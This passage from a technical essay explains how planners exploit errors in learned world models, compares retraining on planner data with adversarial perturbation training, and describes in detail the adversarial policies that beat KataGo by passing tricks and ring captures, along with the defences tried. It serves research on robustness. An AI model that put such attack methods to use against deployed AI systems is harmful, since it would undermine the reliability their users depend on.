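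Crosby and colleagues say that their proposals reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. In a task where the robot had to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the world model predicted that some grasps of the thin bottle would succeed when they failed. The robot sometimes knocked the bottle over, and success fell by one point. The task requires grasping the bottle, so restricting the planner to plausible actions would not have kept it away from this error. Running the planner on its usual problems could find the error.

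### Testing with the planner's own proposals

A developer who runs MuZero with its learned prior before deployment tests the model mostly where it is most accurate, so finding no errors is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Searching with a flatter prior will find more errors and find them sooner, as with the trap that turns up on the fourth simulation instead of the 2,160th. But many of those errors will involve moves that the deployed planner would never examine, and some will involve illegal moves.

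The argument for testing with the planner's own proposals is that the same restriction applies in deployment. If the prior keeps the search away from the trap during the test, it will also do so in deployment, so the error does no harm. This is a good argument as long as the prior, the budget and the starting states stay the same.

The budget is the easiest to change by accident, since faster hardware alone may bring the trap within reach.

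Retraining the policy changes the prior. Crosby and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on its successful attempts, then added the same planner and world model. On a task where the robot opens a drawer and puts a bowl inside, the planner had raised the original policy's success rate from 57.0% to 67.0%. With the fine-tuned policy, it lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 66.0%. The monitor detected failures about as well as before, so Crosby and colleagues attribute the drop to the world model's limitations on this task. The new proposals may not be the only reason, since a better policy also leaves the planner fewer failures to prevent and more successes that it could turn into failures. On a different drawer task, the planner raised the fine-tuned policy's success rate from 81.0% to 95.3%.

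New starting states are harder to assess. The prior is a network trained on familiar states, so it may propose poor actions in unfamiliar ones, where the world model is also likely to be less accurate. Crosby and colleagues made the changes to the starting positions 50% larger without retraining anything. The planner still improved on the nominal policy in seven of eight conditions, and was one point worse in the eighth, where objects were displaced by up to 15 cm. This is fairly reassuring, but it is a mild test of novelty because the training data already included smaller versions of the same changes.

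Even with nothing changed, the test can miss good moves whose prior is wrongly low. Suppose the trap were the best move and the model rated it correctly. With a 1% prior and 50 simulations, MuZero would still play the safe move and get the 0.6 it expected. The mistake would be in the proposals, so comparing predictions with outcomes along the chosen path would not reveal it.

A developer can run the search with a flat prior, then use the selection formula to sort the errors it finds by how many simulations the search would need to reach them with the deployed prior. A 50-simulation search can reach an error behind a move with a 10% prior, so that error needs repair now. An error behind a move with a 1% prior matters if anybody might raise the budget to a few thousand simulations. These numbers hold only for the state in which the developer calculates them. If the safe move's rescaled value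 were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the search would first examine the trap with the 1% prior after about 420 simulations instead of 2,160.

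## Training on the planner's own plans against training on adversarial perturbations

Finding errors with the planner is useful only if repairing them improves the planner, and a different kind of repair may improve it more. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) compared two ways of retraining the same world model for simulated robot tasks. One used the planner's own plans and their outcomes in a simulator. The other used recorded data altered to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible, and this method needed neither the planner nor a simulator. Retraining on the altered data led to more successful planning on all three tasks where both methods were tested.

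### Planning by gradient

The world model was DINO-WM, which Tian and colleagues also tested. The tasks were PushT, Wall and PointMaze, in which the planner steers a ball through a maze. As in Tian and colleagues' tests, each plan had 25 moves in five blocks, and the model predicted one latent state per block.

CEM uses the model only to score plans. But DINO-WM's predictor is a neural network, so a planner can also calculate how the predicted result would change if it changed each action slightly. Gradient-based planning works like this:

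1. Start with a random action sequence $a$.
2. Predict the latent states that follow from it, and calculate the planning loss $\hat L(a)$, which measures how far those states are from the goal.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss, meaning how much it would rise or fall with each action.
4. Shift all the actions a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

The planning loss is

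$$\hat L(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i\,\lVert \hat z_i - z_g\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the predicted state after block $i$, $z_g$ is the goal state and $H$ is 5. In PointMaze and Wall the weights $w_i$ double with each block, so the last state counts 16 times as much as the first. In PushT they halve.

The planner makes 100 of these updates, while CEM makes 9,000 predictions. Agrawal and colleagues report that gradient-based planning on their improved models matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time.

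A gradient planner uses only the slope at its current plan, so if the predicted loss has many small bumps and dips, it can stop in a dip far from the best plan. Attackers also use gradients to make adversarial examples, so a gradient planner is good at finding plans whose loss the model underestimates.

Agrawal and colleagues measure this with the model-simulator gap,

$$G(a)=L(a)-\hat L(a),$$

where $L(a)$ is the planning loss after the simulator has carried out the actions. If the model predicts a loss of 2 and the simulator gives 9, the gap is 7. A positive gap is an optimistic error.

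### The two retraining procedures

Online World Modeling, an adaptation of DAgger to latent world models, retrains on the planner's plans:

1. Take a start and a goal from a recorded trajectory.
2. Run the gradient planner on the world model to get a plan.
3. Carry out the plan in the simulator and encode the resulting images. This gives a corrected trajectory, with the planner's actions and their real consequences.
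4. Train the predictor on the corrected trajectory.

This is the deployed-planner test with a repair at the end. Adversarial World Modeling starts from the recordings:

1. Take a batch of recorded steps, each with a state $z_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next state $z_{t+1}$.
2. Set a radius for states and another for actions, in proportion to how much each varies in the batch.
3. Add random noise $\delta_z$ to the state and $\delta_a$ to the action, within those radii.
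4. Calculate the gradient of the prediction error $\lVert f(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$, where $f$ is the predictor. Shift every number in the noise by 1.25 radii in the direction that increases the error, then cut it back to the radius.
5. Train the predictor to output the original $z_{t+1}$ from the altered state and action.

Step 4 searches for errors, but it measures them against the recording, which contains the outcome of a slightly different action in a slightly different state.

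### Success rates

The table shows the percentage of 50 problems that the planner solved. The planner replanned after every block, up to ten times. The spread is the standard deviation across three batches of 16 problems.

| Task | Original model, gradient planner | Planner data, gradient planner | Adversarial training, gradient planner | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 ± 9 | 76 ± 8 | 92 ± 6 | 92 ± 3 |
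| PointMaze | 68 ± 11 | 88 ± 5 | 98 ± 3 | 92 ± 6 |
| Wall | 80 ± 12 | 80 ± 12 | 96 ± 3 | 82 ± 10 |

Training on the planner's own plans made no difference to the number of problems solved on PushT or Wall, but raised it by ten on PointMaze. Adversarial training raised it by eight on PushT, eight on Wall and 15 on PointMaze. The five-problem difference between the two methods on PointMaze could easily be luck. The eight-problem differences on PushT and Wall are more convincing, though a second set of 50 problems would help.

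Adversarial training also raised success on Reacher from 42% to 76%, above CEM's 66%, and improved the scores on two tasks in which a robot arm pushes a rope or a pile of particles into shape. Agrawal and colleagues give no results for training on the planner's own plans in these tasks. With LeWM, adversarial training raised success from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall, which are smaller gains than with DINO-WM.

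Replanning accounts for much of the success on Wall. An earlier version of the paper reports that an adversarially trained model solved 34% of the Wall problems in a single search without replanning, compared with 94% with replanning. CEM with the original model solved 32%, and Agrawal and colleagues could not reproduce the 74% that Zhou and colleagues had reported. Agrawal and colleagues ran CEM for 30 iterations, and Tian and colleagues found that its Wall plans had already got worse by that point, so the longer search may explain the lower result.

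### Smaller errors, same success

In the earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues also gave the model the true state and action at each step of a trajectory and compared its prediction with the simulator's next state. On PushT, the original model made larger errors on the planner's actions than on the expert's. After either kind of retraining, it no longer did. So training on planner data did correct the model's predictions in the states the planner visits, but PushT success stayed at 76%.

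One reason may be that a planner never gets the true state after the first block. It predicts each state from its previous prediction, so small errors can add up over five blocks, and the model-simulator gap includes this accumulated error. In the revised version, Agrawal and colleagues show that retraining on planner data did not close the gap on PointMaze. Planner data still raised success on that task by 20 points, so a planner can improve a good deal while the gap remains.

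They attribute the failures to a loss surface (the predicted loss as a function of the plan) that stayed rough after retraining on planner data. They show this for PushT by blending the expert's plan, the original model's plan and the retrained model's plan in various proportions on a 50-by-50 grid and calculating the predicted loss for each blend. They also ran the blends in the simulator to confirm that the region around the expert's plan really has a low loss. But a PushT plan has 50 numbers, so the grid shows only a two-dimensional slice for one task. It illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove that roughness caused the failures.

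Suppose a cart rolls one metre for every unit of push, and the goal is 8 metres away. The model predicts this correctly except for pushes near 5, for which it predicts that the cart stops at about 3 metres. The gradient planner starts with a push of 2 and keeps increasing it, because each increase brings the predicted position closer to the goal. At about 4.8 the predicted position starts to fall back, so the planner stops. The model and the simulator both put the cart 3.2 metres short of the goal, so the gap between them is zero and the corrected trajectory contains no model error to train on.

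A planner that starts with a push of 6 easily reaches 8, and its corrected trajectory doesn't contain the error either. The simulator runs only the final plan, and no final plan ends near 5. More planner data would therefore repair this error only if the network generalised from other pushes. The error would hardly affect CEM, because CEM samples pushes on both sides of 5.

Training on the planner's own plans exposes optimistic errors, but each plan corrects the model at only five predicted states. If the surface the planner searches has many false minima, the planner may stop at another one.

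### Smoothing a model and finding its errors

Adversarial training deals with the cart's problem if the recordings include a push such as 5.1. It searches similar pushes, reaches those near 5.0, where the prediction is much too low, and trains the model to predict 5.1 metres there. The correct prediction is 5.0 metres, but an error of 0.1 metres is too small to stop the planner, which continues to 8.

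The same procedure also penalises correct predictions. If the recordings include a push of 7 and the model correctly predicts 7.1 metres for a push of 7.1, adversarial training compares this with the recorded 7.0 metres, counts the difference as an error, and trains the model towards the wrong answer. The search finds disagreements with nearby recordings without checking whether the model is wrong.

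It can still reduce real errors. Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, $x'$ an altered version within radius $\varepsilon$, and $T$ the true dynamics. Suppose the trained model's prediction for $x'$ is within $\eta$ of the recorded outcome $T(x)$, and the true outcome changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the input. Then

$$\lVert f(x')-T(x')\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x')-T(x)\rVert+\lVert T(x)-T(x')\rVert \;\le\; \eta+K\varepsilon.$$

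For the cart, $K$ is 1, so with a radius of 0.1 the altered targets are off by at most 0.1 metres. Where the real system changes gradually, smoothing the model removes large errors near the recordings, even if the developers don't know where those errors are.

Where the real system changes abruptly, $K$ is large and the altered targets can be badly wrong. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre to one side of a cube may fail to lift it. If the recording shows a successful grasp, training on the altered action teaches the model that the near miss also succeeds, which is an optimistic error. This may be why Agrawal and colleagues used a much smaller radius on PushT, where the agent has to make contact with a block, than on Wall and PointMaze.

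The altered states are latent states plus noise, and there may be no image that the encoder would turn into such a state. In that case no true outcome exists, so a simulator cannot be used to check the world model's prediction.

The Wall results are evidence that smoothing matters more than correction. The recordings appear to be the same 1,920 trajectories in which Tian and colleagues found stored positions that moved half as far as the agent. Adversarial training keeps the recorded next state as its target, including the wrong positions, so it can't have corrected that error. Success on Wall still rose from 80% to 96%.

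If the gain came from finding the worst errors, a stronger search for them should produce a better model. Agrawal and colleagues tried two or three gradient steps instead of the single step above. With replanning, success on PointMaze was 94% with one step, 96% with two and 94% with three. On Wall it was 94%, 90% and 94%. Without replanning, Wall success fell from 34% with one step to 8% with two and 14% with three. These results don't rule out that explanation, because one step may already come close to the worst error within such a small radius.

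Agrawal and colleagues varied the perturbation radii on Wall from zero upwards and saw no consistent improvement or decline until the radius for image states became large, when success could drop. At a radius of zero, the procedure is just more training on the original recordings, so perhaps two more passes over the data would have produced most of the gain. However, when Tian and colleagues gave DINO-WM extra training on the mislabelled Wall recordings, it still solved only 42% of problems in a single CEM search. They used a different planner without replanning, so both results can be true.

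Smoothing the world model near the recordings also leaves errors elsewhere. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked a DINO-WM whose predictor had been adversarially trained, and could still mislead it with slight changes to the camera image. Adversarial World Modeling does not change the encoder, which had turned the altered image into the wrong state before the predictor ran.

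If the main obstacle is a rough surface, developers can also change the planner, which doesn't require looking for errors in the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* describes a gradient planner that optimises the intermediate states along with the actions and adds random noise to the states to avoid getting stuck. It also modifies the gradients to make them less sensitive.

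### Whether more planner data would have helped

The two methods didn't get equal amounts of data.

| | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trajectories | 6,000 | 500 | 1,920 |
| Passes over them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded trajectories for adversarial training | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,920 |
| Passes over them | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Radius for image states | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Radius for actions and positions | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

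The difference is probably larger than it looks from these numbers, because a plan covers 25 moves, while the recordings are 50 moves long on Wall, 100 on PointMaze and 100 to 300 on PushT. If adversarial training used whole recordings, it used about 200,000 moves on PointMaze, while training on the planner's plans used 12,500. On Wall, counting both passes, the totals would be 192,000 and 48,000.

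Simulator time was a minor obstacle. A 25-move run takes 0.7 seconds on PointMaze, so all 500 runs would take about six minutes one after another. Even 20,000 runs on PushT would take only a little over five hours, plus planning time.

The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern of results. Planner data helped most on PointMaze, where there was the least of it, and not at all on Wall, where there were as many planner trajectories as recordings. Agrawal and colleagues didn't vary the amount on any one task, so the effect of more data is unknown. They also made only one pass, so they never reran the planner on a problem to check whether the repaired model caused new planning errors.

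Retraining on planner data has worked better elsewhere. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, built RP1, a neural network planner that learns to improve plans inside a frozen world model. On the Cube task, they found that LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. They ran the trained planner, fine-tuned the world model on the resulting trajectories, including the failures, and retrained the planner on the new model.

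The false grasps became much rarer. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another latent world model. Doing nothing already scores 56% on this benchmark, so these gains are larger than they look. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and perfect success scores 100, LeWM rose from 83.4 to 88.6 and PLDM from 66.6 to 84.8.

Sommer and Schilling also retrained the planner, so the repaired model may not account for all of the improvement. They say that the repair reduced model exploitation but didn't eliminate it. They ran two rounds and kept the one that did better on a validation set, which was the second for PLDM but the first for LeWM, so more planner data didn't always help.

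The difference from PushT may lie in the type of error. When the model predicts that a missed grasp will succeed, the error is large and optimistic, so the planner's search favors it. The error then appears in the planner's trajectories, and the simulator corrects it. Planner data helps much less with small bumps in the optimization surface that stop a gradient planner early. RP1 may also handle these bumps better because it can learn when to ignore the gradient.

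### Where each search can go

The planner and the adversarial search cover different parts of the model. A plan starts from a recorded state but can lead anywhere the model predicts a good outcome, including regions far from any recording. It covers a sequence of moves, and the simulator shows what actually happens. The adversarial search examines one step at a time and stays within a fixed radius of a recording, however many gradient steps it takes. Within that radius, it can find both optimistic and pessimistic errors, and it covers every recording, including those in places this planner would never go.

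The earlier version of the paper shows a Wall problem that fits this description. Planning with each of the three models led to states so unfamiliar that a decoder network couldn't turn them back into images. Only the model trained on planner data reached the goal on this problem, but over the 50 Wall problems the adversarially trained model did much better.

The success rates show which retraining helped one gradient planner more on problems that resemble the recordings. They don't show which search exposes more errors, or more important ones. To find out, developers could run the altered actions in the simulator from the recorded states and count how many of the model's predictions were wrong. They could also retrain with random alterations of the same size in place of the worst-case ones. If success rose as much, adversarial training's advantage would come from smoothing alone, not from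 finding errors.

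## Go programs beaten by a search with a different goal

In those robot experiments, the planner and the adversarial search differed in almost every respect, so we can't tell from the results how much the objective mattered. The board game Go allows a closer comparison. KataGo, an open-source program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself with a tree search. Researchers then used almost the same search and training method to build a program whose only objective was to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

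### Games against itself

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo is trained. As in MuZero, a neural network supplies the prior and value estimates for a tree search and learns from the games the search plays. KataGo plays both sides of each game, and its value estimate predicts who will win. Unlike MuZero's search, KataGo's applies the actual rules of the game.

Self-play resembles the deployed-planner test because KataGo's own search proposes the moves and the final score shows whether its win estimates were right. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a KataGo network trained on about 57 million games. They note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

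### A search that predicts its opponent

Their attacking program, the adversary, has a much smaller network than KataGo and starts with random weights. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own moves. The researchers could run the victim's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

KataGo's ordinary search works like MuZero's, with two players taking turns. On the opponent's turns, it follows the move that looks best for the opponent according to KataGo's own network. This suits self-play, where the opponent really does use the same network. The adversary's opponent doesn't, so the researchers made two changes to the search:

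1. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move at random from its probabilities.
2. The average value that the search keeps for each move leaves out positions where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game has ended there, presumably because the adversary's network has learned only from its own turns.

Suppose the adversary can play a sound move, which gives it a 10% chance of winning, or set a trap. If KataGo answers the trap correctly, the adversary's chance falls to 1%. Otherwise it rises to 99%. KataGo's network gives the correct answer a probability of 5%. An ordinary search values a move by the opponent's best reply, so once it finds the correct answer, it values the trap at about 1% and plays the sound move. The adversary's search weights the replies by the network's probabilities, so it values the trap at 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 99%, or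 about 94%, and sets it.

KataGo and the adversary are both rewarded for winning, not for finding errors. But the adversary always plays against the same version of KataGo, so any mistake that KataGo repeats is a dependable way to win.

Predicting KataGo's moves from its network alone treats it as a player that doesn't search, which is weaker than the real KataGo. Wang and colleagues also built a version that reruns KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. They tested it on five positions where the version without search had lost a won game against KataGo. It found the right move in all five, with predicted searches of between 10 and 100,000 simulations.

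An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo that played without search. They moved to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, then raised KataGo's search budget in stages to 131,072 simulations per move.

### Passing too early

The first adversary exploited a flaw in KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo trained on then score the board automatically. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory. Without search, KataGo passed before removing those stones, so the territory didn't count and the adversary could win by passing too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics chip),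 or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers patched KataGo with a hand-written rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But as in the four-plan example, fixing one error led to another. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The rule forces KataGo to move instead. A further adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs.

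### A ring with one empty point

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player removes a group of the opponent's connected stones from the board by filling the last empty point next to it. In this small invented position, X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the adversary's, and dots are empty points.

```
. O O O O O .
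O X X X X X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The 14 X stones form a ring, and the only empty point next to it is the one in the middle. The five O stones inside the ring have no other empty point next to them either. If X plays in the middle, X captures the five O stones and the ring is safe. If O plays there, O captures all 14 X stones.

The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it, and slowly surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. In real games, KataGo's last chance to save the ring comes on average six to eight moves before the capture. A human with a few months' experience might find the saving move. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

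David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information about empty points around the ring without detecting when that information returns to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe.

### Search depth, cost and transfer

The adversary used 600 simulations per move in all of these matches, which were against KataGo without the patch.

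| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans at 128 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Longer searches help, but not reliably. In ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in two with 5,000 and in eight with 500,000. Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version had trained against longer searches and set traps that took more moves to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this version with a million simulations, it found no winning move even with a billion.

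Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played against itself. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched version at 4,096 simulations.

The adversary wins without general skill at Go. It played over 2,300 games against the public on an online server and ranked at about the level of a novice. Increasing its search beyond 600 simulations didn't help.

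The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs that it had not played before, though rarely: Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing.

People did much better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several leading programs the same way. Predicting KataGo's moves helped the researchers find the weakness, but people can exploit it without those predictions.

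### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network with search. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary another 1,155 GPU-days of training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own.

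- **Hand-picked positions.** By December 2023 the official KataGo had trained on these for a year. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks that Tseng and colleagues had found, and they attacked again in May.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated. In the defence stages, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
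- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. This could explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, through self-play from scratch.

The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence. The last column compares the total compute used to produce the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to produce the defended program.

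| Defended program | Attack | Program's simulations | Win rate | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, Dec 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, Dec 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
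| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

This study's estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher, so by its figures the original attack used 10% as much compute as KataGo's training, not 14%. The 467% for the transformer looks high because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, while its adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days from training the original adversary. The additional training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

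In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one in return. Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The rule is part of KataGo's program, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

All three defences beat the attacks they trained on or made them harder. After the February additions, the December ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. But an older ring adversary, trained for another 293 GPU-days, reached the 75% win rate in the table. Nine rounds of training gave better protection at deeper search, where the adversary from outside the series won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The training also reduced KataGo's general strength somewhat, and the hardened version lost 66% of its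 games against the original at 4,096 simulations each.

Humans would see the new ring attacks as the same trick with a different group inside the ring. The networks apparently learned to handle each variation without learning the general rule. Their training data still included the games from earlier rounds, as in DAgger, so the last version beat every earlier adversary but not the next one.

Finding each attack also took far more compute than defending against it. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282. A developer who wanted to continue until no attack worked would use most of the compute on the search. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might work, if a method that needs less compute could generate one. They didn't test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024, so later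 versions may be harder to beat.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations in which a trained agent does badly and keeps a varied collection of them. It needs no training and makes no assumptions about how the agent works. However, a position the agent plays badly matters only if play can lead there. Wang and colleagues constructed a board by hand on which Black can always win with a simple strategy, yet KataGo, playing itself, loses 40% of the time as Black. They describe the board as quite unlike anything in a real game. The adversary's rings are a more serious problem because KataGo's own moves help to build them.

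### How self-play missed it

In a self-play game, both players judge the board with the same network. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when the opponent could capture it in eight moves, its owner sees no need to defend it and the opponent sees nothing to gain by attacking. The ring survives, and the result gives the network no reason to change its estimate. The error is optimistic for one player and pessimistic for the other, so neither player's search exposes it. A planner that runs on a fixed model against a real environment has less of this problem, because the environment's responses don't depend on the planner's estimates.

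Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They also trained an adversary against a fixed KataGo, starting from KataGo's own weights instead of a weak network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had made clear progress. They stopped there, so they can't rule out a later breakthrough. This adversary had the same goal as the successful ones, so the goal alone doesn't explain their success. It probably also helped that the successful adversaries didn't start with KataGo's judgement of which moves were worth trying.

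The successful adversary combined a fixed opponent, a search that predicted that opponent's moves, random initial weights and a series of increasingly strong opponents. No experiment varied these one at a time, so the Go case is a less clean comparison of objectives.

Self-play has the same weakness in a cooperative game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested an agent for Overcooked, in which two players prepare meals together. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. A partner can always ruin a cooperative game by refusing to cooperate, so the paper uses an attack designed to rule out sabotage.

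### Whether the ring matters

Self-play arguably did its job. Strong players don't build a useless group and let the opponent surround it, so self-play concentrated on positions that arise in good games. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for years after its 2019 release, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before their adversary did. The same argument supports testing MuZero with its own prior, on the grounds that an error does no harm in a region the deployed search never enters.

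KataGo chooses only half of the moves in a game. Its prior can steer it away from its own bad moves, but not from positions that an opponent prepares. Once an opponent aimed for rings of stones, KataGo reached them in game after game, and people who studied the records could lead it there too. Such positions were absent from 57 million self-play games, but the developers needed evidence about how KataGo plays against other opponents.

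A program can win games against KataGo without looking for a weakness. One that made random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. These simple programs stopped working well once KataGo used as few as four simulations per move, so they matter much less than the ring. But they suggest that an unusual opponent can sometimes expose errors that a strong one doesn't.

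How much this applies to a robot depends on what else is acting in its environment. In Tian and colleagues' navigation task, the wall isn't positioned to exploit the planner's mistakes, so running the planner on its usual problems is a more representative test. In traffic, other drivers' choices affect what happens. Most drivers aren't trying to cause a crash, but a planner tested only against copies of itself would not encounter their driving habits.

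### Exact rules and wrong estimates

KataGo always predicts correctly what a move does to the board. Its errors are in the network's estimates of who is winning and which moves are worth considering. The adversary's wins are therefore direct evidence about learned evaluations, but only indirect evidence about world models that predict the wrong next state. Both kinds of error can occur in planners that predict a fixed number of steps and use a learned estimate for everything after that. Such an estimate can be as wrong about a dangerous situation as KataGo's is about a ring of stones.

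KataGo searches with the correct rules of Go, so a search that goes deep enough will eventually reach the capture and correct the estimate, which is why the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 72% as KataGo searched longer. On the Wall task, however, the model itself was wrong, and a longer search eventually made the plans worse.

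## An adversary rewarded for finding model error

The adversary trained against KataGo was rewarded for winning games, and KataGo knew the rules of Go exactly. A May 2026 paper deals with models that get the dynamics wrong, and it rewards the adversary for the model's error. Searching for errors then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. Developers can use the same algorithm to learn a task and to look for errors, changing only the reward.

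### A game over the value gap

The paper sets up a game between two players. One chooses the world model and the other chooses a policy:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\bigl|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\bigr|.$$

Here $P$ denotes the real transition probabilities and $\hat P$ the model's. $V_\pi(P)$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $P$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the developers care about. The value gap is the difference between $V_\pi(P)$ and $V_\pi(\hat P)$. The policy player looks for the policy in $\Pi$ with the largest value gap, and the model player tries to make that gap as small as possible.

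A planner would maximise $V_\pi(\hat P)$ alone, but the policy player also needs the true value of every policy it considers, as any search for model error does. That value is hard to obtain, so the policy player needs a substitute that a policy can collect one step at a time.

### Adding up the errors along a path

In a made-up example, a delivery van starts with 100 points of battery charge, and its reward is the charge left when it arrives. The north road goes over a hill. The climb uses 40 points and the descent 10, but the world model ignores slopes and predicts 25 for each. The south road has two legs that use 30 points each, and the model predicts 25 for the first and 30 for the second.

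The paper's derivation goes like this:

1. Compare a policy's value in the real environment with its value in the model. Both equal the immediate reward plus $\gamma$, the discount factor, times the value of the next state. The reward function is the same in both, so only the next states can make a difference.
2. Split that difference in two. One part is the value gap at the next real state, which is the original problem one step later. The other part is
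$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\bigl[\hat V(s')\bigr]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\bigl[\hat V(s')\bigr],$$
where $\hat V$ is the policy's value inside the model. This is the model's rating of the state that the system really reaches, minus its rating of the state that it predicted.
3. Split the gap at the next state in the same way, and keep going. The value gap becomes a sum of these errors along the path that the policy takes in the real environment:
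$$V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$
4. Replace every error by its absolute value. The total can only grow.
5. Assume that $\hat V$ changes by at most $L_v$ for each unit of distance between two states. Then $|\varepsilon(s,a)|$ is at most $L_v\,W(s,a)$, where $W(s,a)$ is the distance between the real and the predicted next state. (If outcomes are random, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

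The first three steps are exact. On the north road, the van has 60 points after the climb, but the model predicted 75. The model predicts that the second leg will use 25, so its values for these two states are 35 and 50, and $\varepsilon$ is −15. The descent takes the van from 60 to 50, but the model predicted 35, so $\varepsilon$ is +15. The errors cancel, so the model's prediction for the whole trip is right. Steps 4 and 5 turn the same two errors into 15 + 15 = 30.

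### The Error-MDP

The bound after step 5 has the same form as a policy's total reward, with $W(s,a)$ in place of the reward. The researchers therefore define a new Markov decision process, the Error-MDP, with the same states and actions and the real dynamics, in which the reward for each step is the model's error on that step. Their Theorem 9 states

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\bigr|\;\le\;\gamma\,L_v\,V^*(M_{\text{err}}).$$

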